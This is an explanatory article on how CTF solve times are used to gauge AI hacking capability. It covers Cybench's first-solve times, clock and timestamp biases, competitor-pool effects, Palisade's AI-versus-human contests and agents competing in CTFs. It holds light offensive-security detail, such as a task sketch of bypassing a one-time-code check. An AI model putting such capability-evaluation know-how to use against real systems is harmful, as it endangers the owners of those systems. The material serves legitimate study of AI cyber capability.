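# Time-to-Solve as a Measure of AI Cyber Capability

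## What solve time measures and why evaluators use it

In a Capture the Flag (CTF) competition, a type of hacking contest, organisers prepare programs, files or whole computers with deliberate security flaws and hide a string of text, the flag, behind each flaw. Competitors who exploit a flaw can read its flag and submit it to a scoring server as proof, which earns them points. The server also logs when each flag arrives. The solve time is the interval from a stated starting event to the submission of a correct flag. Organisers kept these times for their scoreboards, and researchers who test AI systems for hacking ability have since used them for other purposes.

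Most CTF tasks are single challenges that exercise one skill, such as breaking a badly designed cipher or working out what a compiled program does. Hack The Box, a company that runs a practice platform for hackers, also offers larger tasks called machines. A machine is a whole computer that the competitor must break into, first gaining a foothold as an ordinary user and then taking full control as the administrator, or "root". According to Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs*, the platform releases one new machine a week and grades each as Easy, Medium, Hard or Insane; single challenges also have a Very Easy grade. The first person to solve a new release wins "first blood", which brings extra points, and that person's solve time is the first-blood time. A machine has separate first bloods for the foothold (user blood) and the full takeover (root blood), and different people frequently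 win them, according to Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026).

AI researchers more often report a pass rate, which is the share of tasks solved or attempts that succeed on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. Some count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and write the result as pass@k. A pass rate reflects whether the system found the flag, but not how long it took.

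### One challenge, three measurements

"Solve time" can refer to three different quantities, including human time and agent time. Human time describes a challenge by how long people take to solve it. In *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark in which the solver attacks AI systems, people who solved a challenge called bear4 needed 41.6 hours on average. Agent time describes the models by how long they take to solve the same challenge. Language models solved bear4 in 0.4 to 1.4 minutes, which doesn't change its human time. Some evaluators measure agent time in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, instead of minutes.

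The remaining quantity is a trend across many tasks, in which bear4 would be a single data point. An analyst would collect the release dates and first-blood times of hundreds of tasks from different years and check whether newer tasks are solved faster than older ones were. Security Boulevard did this for 423 Hack The Box machines and found that first-blood times fell by about 16% a year. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports faster solving in six years of data from a training platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Such a trend reflects the people who competed and the tools they used, and doesn't measure any particular AI system.

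Human solve time also depends on who is being timed. Hack The Box estimates the difficulty of its challenges from the time a median participant takes, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), whereas a first-blood time comes from the fastest competitor. On a challenge named CorpoFeed, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives a mean of 3.0 hours for beginners and 0.62 hours (about 37 minutes) for experts.

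A long human time also doesn't always mean a hard task. About 82% of the people in the bear4 figures solved it, and *AIRTBench* treats it as one of the simpler challenges. The same benchmark lists an average of 2,439.9 hours for a challenge called brig1, which is over a hundred days and so presumably includes time when people weren't working on it. Even so, the order of the times carried some information. No model solved brig1 or brig2, whose average is nearly as long, while three models solved turtle (1,296.5 hours) in 10% of their attempts.

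Treating a first-blood time as a human time was harmless when only people competed, but it is less so now that AI agents compete too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called CAI, reports that in a 2025 contest between AI and human teams, CAI took first blood on a challenge named ThreeKeys four minutes ahead of a human team. Recording that time in a table of human times would make the entry four minutes too short, and the error would be larger wherever agents win by more.

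### Timing attackers before AI

Security researchers were timing break-ins long before anyone tested language models. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues observed that nobody can guarantee a computer system is completely secure, so its owner would like to know how well it withstands attack and what losses to expect. Counting the system's defenses does not answer that, but measuring the effort an intruder must spend to break in might.

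In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used experiments in which people tried to break into systems, and recorded the times between successful breaches. They divided an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. Breaches should be rare while the attacker is learning, and rare again once the attacker has exhausted known methods and must invent new ones. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of a breach in the next hour did not depend on how much time had passed since the last one. Engineers use the same mathematics to model the failure of machine parts, and Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that the engineers' methods might also apply to security.

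In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) defined time-to-compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain some level of privilege on some component of a system. Working at Idaho National Laboratory on industrial control systems, they calculated an expected time from the number of known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill, without timing anyone. In their model, an attacker who doesn't already have a working exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw) must find or write one for a known flaw or, if that fails, wait for someone to discover a new flaw.

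The case of an expert is simple enough to work through. The probability of already holding a suitable exploit is

P = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known vulnerabilities on the component, m the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k the number of vulnerabilities in the public catalogue, then 9,447. The model gives an expert 450 ready exploits. Against a component with 19 known vulnerabilities, P comes to about 0.60. An attack with a ready exploit takes one day on average, and an expert without one needs 5.8 days, so the expected time is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. For a novice, with 50 ready exploits and the ability to use only 15% of the known flaws, the model gives 55.5 days. When the system's owners cut the component's vulnerabilities from 19 to 11, the expert's time rose only to 3.8 days.

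These figures are less certain than they look. The one-day average rests partly on the Swedish experiments, in which two amateurs needed roughly four hours for a breach. McQueen and colleagues rounded this up to a working day, "somewhat arbitrarily" in their words. They also said that they had not validated the estimates and that reliable data were lacking. A later reworking, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, addressed mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

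*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) examined every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. It found that a log-normal distribution, which allows for a long tail of very large values, fitted the times between intrusions better than the assumed exponential distribution. But the time between two intrusions on an office computer includes all the weeks when nobody was trying to break in, so it is some evidence of exposure and much weaker evidence of the effort required.

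A CTF competition fixes several of these problems. The start time is recorded, people try seriously to solve the challenges from the first minutes, and the flag is a clear test of whether they succeeded. Competitions are less realistic, though, because competitors know that a flaw exists and that someone meant them to find it, which no real attacker can count on.

### What time offers an evaluator

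The first reason evaluators use solve time is its low cost. McQueen and colleagues had to guess attackers' times because they lacked data, but competitions now produce such times every weekend as a by-product of scoring. Hiring professionals to work through forty hard tasks under observation would be expensive.

Solve time also puts easy and hard tasks on a single scale, so the gaps between them can be measured. For Hack The Box machines released before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the median root-blood time in Security Boulevard's figures was 55 minutes for Easy machines, 106 for Medium, 261 for Hard and 927 (over fifteen hours) for Insane. The times rise in the same order as the labels, which is some evidence that both track difficulty. But the steps are uneven, which the labels don't show. Medium machines took about twice as long as Easy ones, and Insane machines took three and a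 half times as long as Hard ones. Because the times span such a wide range, analysts usually work with their logarithms, so that an increase from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as one from 10 to 20 hours.

A recorded time is also harder to dispute than a difficulty label. In *When "Easy" isn't easy*, a post on Hack The Box's own blog, 0xdf (2024) responds to beginners who found Easy tasks very hard, and concedes that the word is meaningful only relative to a baseline. A time also depends on a baseline, the people who were racing, and a weak field will make an ordinary task look formidable. But evaluators can look up a task's first-blood time, whereas they have little to settle a disagreement about whether it is "Hard".

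Solve time also allows evaluators to compare AI systems with people, which is the comparison governments and the public mostly want. Outsiders learn very little from hearing that a system solves a fifth of a benchmark, but they can at least picture it solving tasks that took the fastest human team an hour. Agent developers make the comparison directly. *CAI* (2025) compares its agent's time on each Hack The Box machine and challenge with the human first-blood time. This puts the agent's speed and the human yardstick in one ratio, which is legitimate as long as the reader knows which number describes the agent and which the human.

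Finally, solve time can still distinguish between systems when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that they solve nearly all of its tasks and their scores no longer separate them. Something close to this happened in the contest where CAI won ThreeKeys. CAI solved 19 of the 20 challenges and other AI teams also scored about 15,900 points, but CAI ranked first among them because it captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next team. Its developers concluded in *Cybersecurity AI* that timing was becoming the "primary differentiator". They had an interest in that conclusion because they won the tie-break, but it does follow from the scores. Perfect scores are becoming more common in human contests too. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* counts two teams that cleared every challenge at one annual event in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026,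 though the set of challenges also changed.

Agent time and the first-blood trend have this last advantage, but human time does not. The human time of an existing task is fixed, so once a system has solved the longest task in a set, it cannot reach a higher human time on that set.

### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from a Stanford group, did the most to bring first-blood times into AI evaluation. It contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024: 17 from a Hack The Box event, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert, which a government body organises. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. In one task, the solver receives a website's source code, finds a username and password in it, and must then get past a faulty check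 of one-time codes to reach the flag. The group wrote a solution script for every task to make sure it could be solved.

Cybench labels each task with its "first solve time", the time the first human team needed to solve it in the original competition. Two earlier collections of CTF tasks for language models, InterCode-CTF and the NYU CTF Dataset, relied on points that organisers had assigned before anyone attempted the tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered such points subjective. Each earlier collection drew on only one competition, so its points came from a single source. Cybench took tasks from four sets of organisers and used minutes as a common unit.

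The Stanford group also used the times to choose tasks across a wide range of difficulty. The times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, for a cryptography task called Robust CBC. That is a ratio of 747 to 1, and the tasks are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The group deliberately included tasks well beyond what models could then do, because the tasks in InterCode-CTF had taken its own creators an average of 3.5 minutes, which left little room for a system to improve.

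It was unclear whether human solve times would reflect how hard tasks are for AI models, but the first results suggested that they do. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved no task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, and at least one of them solved 73% of the tasks that had taken 11 minutes or less. Cybench's public leaderboard therefore lists the longest first solve time among the tasks each model solved, along with three pass rates: for tasks solved without guidance, for tasks solved with step-by-step guidance, and for individual steps.

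However, Zhang and colleagues judged that first solve times were difficult to compare directly across competitions. They therefore put little weight on GPT-4o's success, with step-by-step guidance, on a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes. That task came from HKCert, while the other results near the top came from other competitions.

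## When the clock starts and stops

First solve times from different competitions are hard to compare partly because the clocks behind them timed different things. Five events lie between the publication of a challenge and its appearance on the scoreboard as solved. The organiser releases the challenge, its files or server become usable, a competitor starts work on it, the competitor finds the flag, and the competitor submits it. Most scoreboards log only the submission, and analysts then subtract the release time or the start of the whole contest. What they get is a sum:

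recorded time = waiting + work + submission delay

Solve time combines waiting time and working time. Waiting time includes everything before the first attempt, whether the server was still booting or the competitor was asleep or busy with another challenge. Only working time depends on how hard the challenge is, but analysts usually have just the total.

### One machine or dozens of challenges

Hack The Box releases a new machine each Saturday, and players in the forum thread *Notification for New Machines* think the company announces it on the Thursday before. Anyone who wants first blood can be ready at the release hour and has no other new machine to solve, so the winner probably starts within a few minutes of release.

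A contest that publishes dozens of challenges at once is different, because no team can begin all of them immediately. If a team starts a challenge three hours into the contest and solves it in 30 minutes, its recorded time is 3 hours 30 minutes, seven times as long as the team worked on it. A player's log in ctf.gg's *BlockCTF 2024 100% Speedrun WR (7:38:22)* has one solve at 42 minutes 37 seconds and the next at 57 minutes 7 seconds. If the player went straight from one challenge to the other, the second took less than 15 minutes, but its time measured from the start of the contest is 57 minutes. On practice sites that stay open for years, the time since release can be far longer than the time spent working. One user's log on the University of Zaragoza's (Unizar) platform has three flags submitted 20 and 14 minutes apart, each marked as solved "2 years, 3 months after release".

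The wait before a team starts a challenge affects first solve times less, since they come from the fastest of many teams and someone probably opens each challenge in the first few minutes. But only a few teams can solve a hard challenge, and its recorded time depends on when they start it. If they do the easy challenges first, the times for the hard ones include more waiting as well as more work, which exaggerates the gap between easy and hard challenges.

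In the President's Cup, run by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, each team starts its own session instead of sharing a start time with the others. According to CISA's *President's Cup 6 Key Information*, teams have six hours in the qualifying rounds and can't pause the timer. A solve time measured from the start of the session therefore excludes the wait before the team begins, but it still includes any time the team spends on other challenges first.

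According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, the median times behind Hack The Box's difficulty estimates run from when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server until the participant submits the flag. This is closer to the time spent working, but if a player downloads everything in the first minute and starts on a file three hours later, those three hours still count. Cybench counted from the release or the contest's start, so the same solve could have a shorter time in Hack The Box's figures than in Cybench.

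### How Cybench collected its times

Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct Cybench's first solve times from scoreboards and chat messages, using a different procedure for almost every competition.

The Hack The Box tasks came from the Cyber Apocalypse 2024 contest. Its website didn't list first solve times, but it showed when each team solved each challenge. Zhang and colleagues took the eight teams that had solved every challenge, copied their timestamps by hand, subtracted the contest's start time and kept the lowest of the eight results for each task.

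Restricting the data to eight teams can only make the times too long, because the fastest of the eight can't beat the fastest of all 5,730 teams in the contest (panawesome, 2024, *Cyber Apocalypse 2024 event recap*). The error is probably proportionally largest on easy tasks, where any of several thousand teams might have been first. On the hardest tasks, the eight were likely to be near the front anyway.

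Measuring from the contest's start could also lengthen the times if some challenges were released later, though Zhang and colleagues found nothing to suggest that they were. Even so, Hack The Box's *Cyber Apocalypse 2024* had 67 challenges and capped teams at 20 players, so even a full team had more than three challenges per player, and the times may include periods before anyone began the task. Taking the fastest time among the eight teams reduces this bias, because it favours teams that reached the task early, but the result is then too low to represent typical human effort. The Hack The Box times are also in whole minutes, while most of the others include seconds. This hardly matters for a six-hour task, but it matters more for the shortest one, which has a time of two minutes.

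The records for the SekaiCTF tasks are better. An automated channel on the chat service Discord announced every first solve, and the organisers documented when they released each wave of challenges. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each challenge's release time from the time of its first solve. This removes the error from staggered releases, but the result still includes any time a challenge waited while teams worked on others.

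The queue may have affected the most extreme time in the benchmark. Robust CBC went unsolved for almost 25 hours, and Diffecient, from the same 2022 contest, for 7 hours 34 minutes. Project SEKAI's *SEKAI CTF 2022 Challenges and Solutions* (2022) lists ten solves for Robust CBC and seven for Diffecient. It is odd that more teams solved Robust CBC if it was really three times harder. Perhaps strong teams left it for the second day. The organisers did rate it a level harder than Diffecient, so its long time may still partly reflect its difficulty. Without Robust CBC, the ratio between Cybench's longest and shortest times drops from 747 to 227.

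Glacier also announced first solves automatically, and its organisers confirmed that they had released everything at the same time. It was therefore correct to subtract the contest's start time from the time of each first solve. The main remaining bias is queueing, which again makes the measured times too long.

The two HKCert tasks have the least reliable times. People wrote the announcements by hand, and the organisers released challenges in waves without saying which challenges were in each wave. For Back to the Past, Zhang and colleagues used 32 minutes, the time of an announcement that ten teams had solved it. The first team presumably finished earlier, so 32 minutes is too long.

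For MOTP, the announcement came 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest. A second wave of tasks had come out at the four-hour mark, and the organisers had labelled MOTP "easy", so Zhang and colleagues assumed it belonged to that wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the time should be up to four hours longer. The choice between 52 and 292 minutes rested on the kind of subjective rating that solve times were meant to replace. GPT-4o's 52-minute result also comes from this task.

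Copying times by hand also introduces errors. One results table in *Cybench* gives 33 minutes for a task called Network Tools, and the others give 42.

Most of these biases make recorded times too long, so short times are more trustworthy than long ones. When the starting point is right, a recorded time of 11 minutes means that the winning team worked for 11 minutes or less, but a team with a recorded time of five hours could have worked for only twenty minutes. Cybench's early finding that unguided models solved nothing above 11 minutes is still fairly reliable because the models failed on all 29 tasks above that time, though the order of those 29 tasks is much less reliable.

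### Release hours, outages and withheld flags

The hour of release determines who can compete from the first minute. In Hack The Box's *Official Atom Discussion*, a forum thread about a machine called Atom, a player wrote at 12:47 US Mountain time that the timer had 12 minutes left. In summer, a release at about 13:00 Mountain time is 19:00 UTC, which is Saturday evening in Europe, half past midnight in India and early Sunday morning in Japan. If Hack The Box always releases at the same hour, this shouldn't create a trend over time, since the same people are awake every week. But it does lengthen solve times for hard machines, because a typical Insane machine went unsolved long enough that a European player working alone would either miss a night's sleep or have it counted in the solve time.

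Contests change their starting hours and weekdays. SekaiCTF began on a Friday at 16:00 UTC in 2022 and on a Saturday at 01:00 UTC in 2025, according to pwn.college's *SekaiCTF 2022* and *SekaiCTF 2025*. The 2022 start suited Europeans after work, and the 2025 start suited East Asians on a free morning. Cyber Apocalypse opened on a Saturday at 13:00 UTC in 2024, according to forbytten's *Hack The Box Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, but Hack The Box scheduled the 2026 edition for the same hour on a Friday, when many Europeans are at work. An analyst who compares solve times across editions could mistake the effects of these changes for a change in skill.

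Server trouble adds delay too. In the Atom thread, players describe a timer on the older version of the site that was three hours off, an error message reading "Machine is not released yet", and instances (a player's running copies of the machine) that failed to start. In Hack The Box's *Official ScriptKiddie Discussion*, a player noticed that two parts of the site showed different first-blood results. Players therefore couldn't always begin at the scheduled release hour, though these posts don't establish that any winner lost time, and some of the failures may have come after the race was over.

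Hack The Box changed how users access its machines in January 2026. *Dedispawn for all!* (2026) announced that every user would have a private instance of each machine, and that free and VIP subscribers would have to use a service called Release Arena for new releases. It promised access on Saturdays "without a wait for boot-time" and said this would help people competing for first bloods. Recorded times could therefore fall in early 2026 without anyone hacking faster. Any drop may be small, because Release Arena had existed for years and serious competitors could already use it.

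The clock may stop late because a team can find a flag and hold it back, perhaps to hide its progress from rivals. AISEC, another CTF, forbids this "flag hoarding" and tells teams to submit flags as they find them. The eCTF, run by the US research organisation MITRE, gives bonus points to the first team to capture a flag in order to discourage hoarding, according to MITRE's *Scoring System*. Hack The Box's first-blood bonus creates the same incentive. Submission delay is therefore probably seconds on a Hack The Box machine, but could be hours in a contest that rewards only the final total.

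### What a fixed delay does to a trend

A delay that never changes might seem harmless, but it hides part of any improvement. Suppose every recorded time includes 5 minutes that no competitor can avoid, such as booting the machine and connecting to it. If the work falls from 20 minutes to 10, the recorded time falls from 25 to 15. The true fall is 50% and the recorded fall is 40%. In general,

recorded fall = true fall × t / (t + d)

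where t is the original work time and d the delay. The distortion is greatest for short tasks. With the same 5 minutes of delay, a halving from 55 minutes of work looks like a fall of 46%, and a halving from 927 minutes looks like almost exactly 50%. Easy machines will thus seem to improve more slowly than Insane ones even if competitors get faster at both by the same percentage.

When the organiser removes the delay, the error reverses and the recorded times overstate the improvement. If the 5-minute delay disappears while the work still takes 20 minutes, the recorded time falls by 20%, from 25 minutes to 20, although the work is no faster. If the work time also halves, the recorded time falls by 60%, from 25 minutes to 10.

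The five-minute delay also affects comparisons between AI and people. An agent that needs 2 minutes for a task that takes a person 20 is ten times faster. If both times include the delay, they become 7 and 25 minutes, and the agent appears only about 3.6 times faster. If the evaluator starts the agent with the server already running but takes the person's time from a scoreboard that includes the delay, the agent appears 12.5 times faster.

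### Claude's late start

A delay can change a ranking as well as a trend. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its language model Claude in the AI vs Humans contest, where CAI took first blood on ThreeKeys. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that the researcher launching Claude was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges and placed 30th of 161 teams, fourth among the eight AI teams. Anthropic then plotted the results as if Claude had started on time, which put it 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

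The half-hour correction raised Claude eight places, to 22nd, because the contest ranked teams with the same number of solves by speed. It is reasonable to discount the researcher's move, which had nothing to do with Claude's ability, but Anthropic adjusted only its own entry. Human teams that logged on late kept their delays, so 22nd is a generous estimate of where Claude would have placed if everyone had started together. Claude also had several copies working in parallel, which left fewer challenges waiting to be started.

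The claim to first place among AI teams is harder to reconcile with the organisers' table. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* lists CAI 20th and an agent run by Palisade Research, the contest's co-organiser, 21st. An entry that moved up from 30th to 22nd would still rank below both. Anthropic counts eight AI teams and the organisers' table lists seven agents, so Anthropic and the organisers may have used different versions of the scoreboard.

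Even an unadjusted rank depends on when it is recorded. *Cybersecurity AI* reports that CAI ranked sixth overall during the first three hours, after which its developers paused it. It was 20th by the end of the 48-hour contest.

### What a timestamp record needs

To separate work from the rest, an analyst needs these times for each challenge and each solver, all in UTC and to the second:

- when the organiser released that particular challenge
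- when its files or server became usable, and any later outages
- when the solver first opened it, and when the solver began work
- when the solver found the flag
- when the scoring server accepted it

The record should also state how many other challenges were open at the time, how many people or agents the team had, and whether the rules rewarded speed. It should include every team's solves, so that readers don't have to estimate the fastest time from a sample of eight. Difficulty labels need dates too, because they can change. Players in the Atom thread report that Hack The Box changed that machine from Easy to Medium overnight.

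Organisers can automatically log when a challenge is released, when a server starts and when a competitor submits the flag. It is harder to record when a competitor starts work or finds the flag, because both happen on the competitor's own computer. AI agents can log every command, but people rarely do. For human solvers, the best substitute is usually the time from first access to submission, which is an upper limit on the time they spent working.

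## Who is racing: the effect of the competitor pool

Even with perfect timestamps, first-blood times would depend on who entered. A first-blood time is the fastest of all the entrants' times, and the fastest time in a large group tends to be lower than in a small one. If a platform doubles its membership and no member gets better, its first-blood times will still tend to fall. An analyst could easily mistake that for a gain in skill or better tools.

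### The fastest of N solvers

Let F(t) be the probability that one solver finishes within time t, and suppose that N solvers work separately. The challenge is still unsolved at time t only if all N have failed so far, which has probability (1 − F(t))^N. The probability that someone has solved it is therefore

F_min(t) = 1 − (1 − F(t))^N

*A sufficient condition for a linear speedup in competitive parallel computing* (2019) derives the same formula for computers racing to solve one problem.

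The size of the effect depends on the shape of F. The Weibull distribution is a common choice for waiting times and keeps the algebra short. Under it, one solver is still working at time t with probability exp(−(t/λ)^k). The scale λ sets the typical time, and the shape k sets how widely the times spread around it. Raising this to the power N gives

exp(−N(t/λ)^k) = exp(−(t / (λN^(−1/k)))^k)

This is another Weibull distribution with the same k, but its scale is λN^(−1/k). The first-blood time therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k).

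Suppose the median solver needs 10 hours. At k = 1 (the exponential distribution), the median first-blood time is 6 minutes with 100 solvers and 3 minutes with 200. At k = 2, it is 60 minutes with 100 solvers and 42 with 200.

| Shape k | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Fall when the pool doubles | Fall when the pool grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 75% | 99% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 90% |
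| 2 | 0.52 | 29% | 68% |

A wider spread of solve times makes the effect larger because more people finish in a small fraction of the typical time, so each newcomer has a better chance of beating the record by a lot. Hard tasks plausibly have a wide spread. Someone who spots the flaw at once might finish in an hour, while an equally able person who follows a false lead loses a day. But some tasks are hard because they are long. If a machine takes twenty moderately difficult steps, good and bad luck tend to even out, which narrows the spread. An analyst should therefore estimate k from the full list of solve times, since a first-blood time alone isn't enough to estimate it.

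The formula assumes that all N solvers start together, work independently and have times drawn from the same distribution. Solvers can differ in skill, since F can describe a mixed population, as long as newcomers resemble existing solvers. But a platform that grows by attracting beginners adds hardly anyone who could win first blood. The Weibull distribution also ignores any fixed delay. If every solver needs at least 5 minutes, doubling the pool in the k = 1 example cuts the time from 11 minutes to 8, or by 27% instead of 50%. Pool growth should therefore matter less for easy tasks in big contests, where the winner is already close to the minimum possible time.

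The formula can test whether pool growth could explain a fall in solve times. At picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon's student competition, Kearns and colleagues found that the median first solve time on hard challenges dropped from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Pool growth alone would explain this drop only if the pool had grown eightfold at k = 1 or 64-fold at k = 2. The 2026 contest had 2,978 teams, while Anthropic reports 10,460 for 2025, of which 6,533 solved at least one challenge. The two counts may define a team differently, but they show no such growth.

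Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible cause, though their platform doesn't record which tools people use. They reject easier challenges as an explanation because the difficulty calibration stayed stable, and leaked flags because leaks usually show up as delayed bursts of solves by weaker teams. Their case against an influx of stronger entrants is weaker. It rests on newcomers doing much better in 2026 while only 41% of returning users improved their percentile rank, compared with 84% before AI tools were widespread, but strong newcomers would produce the same pattern by pushing returning users down the rankings. The results of US school teams are better evidence against an influx. The share of these teams that solved any hard challenge rose from about a fifth in 2025 to half in 2026, and it seems unlikely that so many expert teenagers joined at once.

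### Elite teams and typical experts

First-blood times come from the fastest competitors in the pool. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of the international team TheHackersCrew, describes the writer's first contest, a solo event scheduled to last 48 hours. The writer solved every challenge in two hours. The organisers presumably expected most entrants to need far longer, but first-blood times would leave those slower entrants out.

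Some of this speed is specific to contests. When Palisade Research asked the human teams that had kept up with AI agents how they did it, the teams credited years of competitive play and familiarity with the standard techniques. Regular players recognise common types of puzzle and often have code ready for them. A professional who knows as much about security but doesn't compete would probably take longer. A first-blood time of one hour could therefore correspond to several hours for a competent professional, and the ratio probably varies from task to task. This may partly explain why Peters, a researcher who relied heavily on first-blood times, found that AI models could manage only tasks of about six minutes.

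Team size also matters, because scoreboards record elapsed time rather than person-hours. The invitation-only Airbnb contest that Claude entered in 2025 allowed up to five people per team. One hour on its scoreboard could represent five person-hours if a full team worked on one challenge, or one person-hour if each member worked on a different challenge. Teams at Cyber Apocalypse 2025 averaged only 2.3 registered players, so treating a team's time as one person's time probably causes less error there for most entrants, but the teams that win first bloods may be much larger than average.

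The choice of human comparison group can change a result severalfold. In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a contest with separate tracks for AI-assisted and human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 active AI teams, whose agents worked under human supervision, with 958 human-only teams. By median solve time per challenge, the AI teams were 1.4 times as fast across all solving teams, 2.9 times as fast in the top 10% of each track and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%.

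This doesn't necessarily mean that AI helps strong teams more. Only teams that solve a challenge have a solve time, and 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. AI probably let weak teams finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, and their slow times raised the AI median. Comparing only the top 5% reduces this problem, but it leaves about six AI teams to compare with 48 human teams, if the percentages refer to active teams.

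### Palisade's two contests

Palisade Research, which studies what attackers can do with AI systems, used two contests in March 2025 to compare AI agents with large pools of human competitors. It wanted to know whether outside developers competing for prizes would reveal more AI capability than a single in-house team could. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reports the results.

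The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had $7,500 in prizes and 403 registered teams, 158 of which solved at least one of the 20 challenges. Palisade used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, which agents could solve locally without attacking a remote machine. It set the difficulty so that one of its own earlier agents would solve about half the challenges. The outside entrants did much better, and four of the seven agents solved 19.

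CAI placed 20th, the best result by an agent. That put it in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. The registered total includes hundreds of teams that may never have opened a challenge.

Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, was larger and more varied, with 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 of which solved at least one challenge. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th, in the top 10% of registered teams or the top 21% of active teams. Palisade's own three agents solved five, three and two challenges. About two thirds of the challenges required interaction with a remote machine, which Palisade's software wasn't designed for.

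CAI's final rank is also a poor measure of how it compared with the human teams while it was running. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, it competed for only three hours of the five-day event and was 22nd when it stopped. More than 800 teams passed it afterwards. CAI's developers also report its score as 30 of 77 flags, while Palisade reports it as 20 of 62 challenges, presumably because some challenges had several flags.

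Palisade then estimated that the agents had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, meaning that they have a 50% chance of solving tasks that take humans about an hour. It measured human time using Hack The Box's median time from first accessing a task to getting the flag (Appendix C).

It is less clear which competitors the one-hour figure describes. The main text attributes it to "a median CTF participant", but the label on the underlying chart refers to the top 1% of human teams. Appendix C may reconcile the two descriptions. Palisade treated leaderboard position as a measure of expertise, selected some top percentage of teams as the experts, and calculated human times from their results. On this reading, the hour is the median among roughly 40 to 80 leading teams, depending on whether the 1% refers to active or registered teams. A typical entrant would then have needed longer.

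Palisade repeated the calculation for other percentages and found that the estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude". The choice of percentage is therefore unlikely to change a horizon of minutes into one of days. But it could still change an estimate from, say, 30 minutes to two hours, which would matter a great deal to anyone tracking progress from year to year.

Widening the group of experts also creates a selection problem. Thousands of teams may solve an easy challenge, including many ordinary players, but perhaps only fifty solve a hard one. Because the median time includes only teams that finish, it leaves out more of the slower teams on hard tasks, making human times for those tasks too short compared with those for easy tasks. The top 1% of teams solve most challenges, so using only their times keeps the group more consistent across tasks, but it measures unusually good players.

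CAI stopped early, after three hours, and might have solved more tasks with more time, so the one-hour estimate of its capability is probably too low.

### When the entrants use AI

Comparisons between agents' and people's solve times assume that the people worked without AI. That was already doubtful by 2025. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a competitor's account from a security consultancy, reports that almost half the players in the room at the 2025 BSidesSF contest had ChatGPT open. ChatGPT could solve the easy challenges, which left people more time for the hard ones.

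At BSidesSF in 2026, the top ten teams had fully automated their solving. Their software watched for new challenges, launched several agents at each one and submitted any flag that appeared. Most challenges were solved within minutes of release. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, so speed decided their ranking. One competitor, who had come fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same performance without a language model would have placed about 75th in 2026.

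Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report something similar from DiceCTF 2026, a harder contest. Teams that openly credited their agents were the first to solve several medium-difficulty challenges. Other teams may have used agents without saying so.

A human baseline that includes AI-assisted solve times partly reflects the AI capability it is meant to measure. Suppose the fastest people need 60 minutes for a type of task and an agent needs 10. In a human-only contest, the agent is six times faster than first blood. If entrants bring the same agent to the next contest, first blood falls to 10 minutes and the agent's advantage disappears, although neither the people nor the agent has changed. A time horizon based on the new contest would also be too short, because a task that takes people 60 minutes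 would count as a 10-minute task. A chart of first-blood times would show a sixfold speed-up, which an analyst might wrongly credit to human skill.

Studies designed to compare people with agents can have the same problem. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run. But 41 of the 95 human participants had an AI assistant from the organisers, so the agent was competing partly against other AI. Teams also handed larger parts of the work to AI as the contest went on, so late solves probably involved less human work than early ones.

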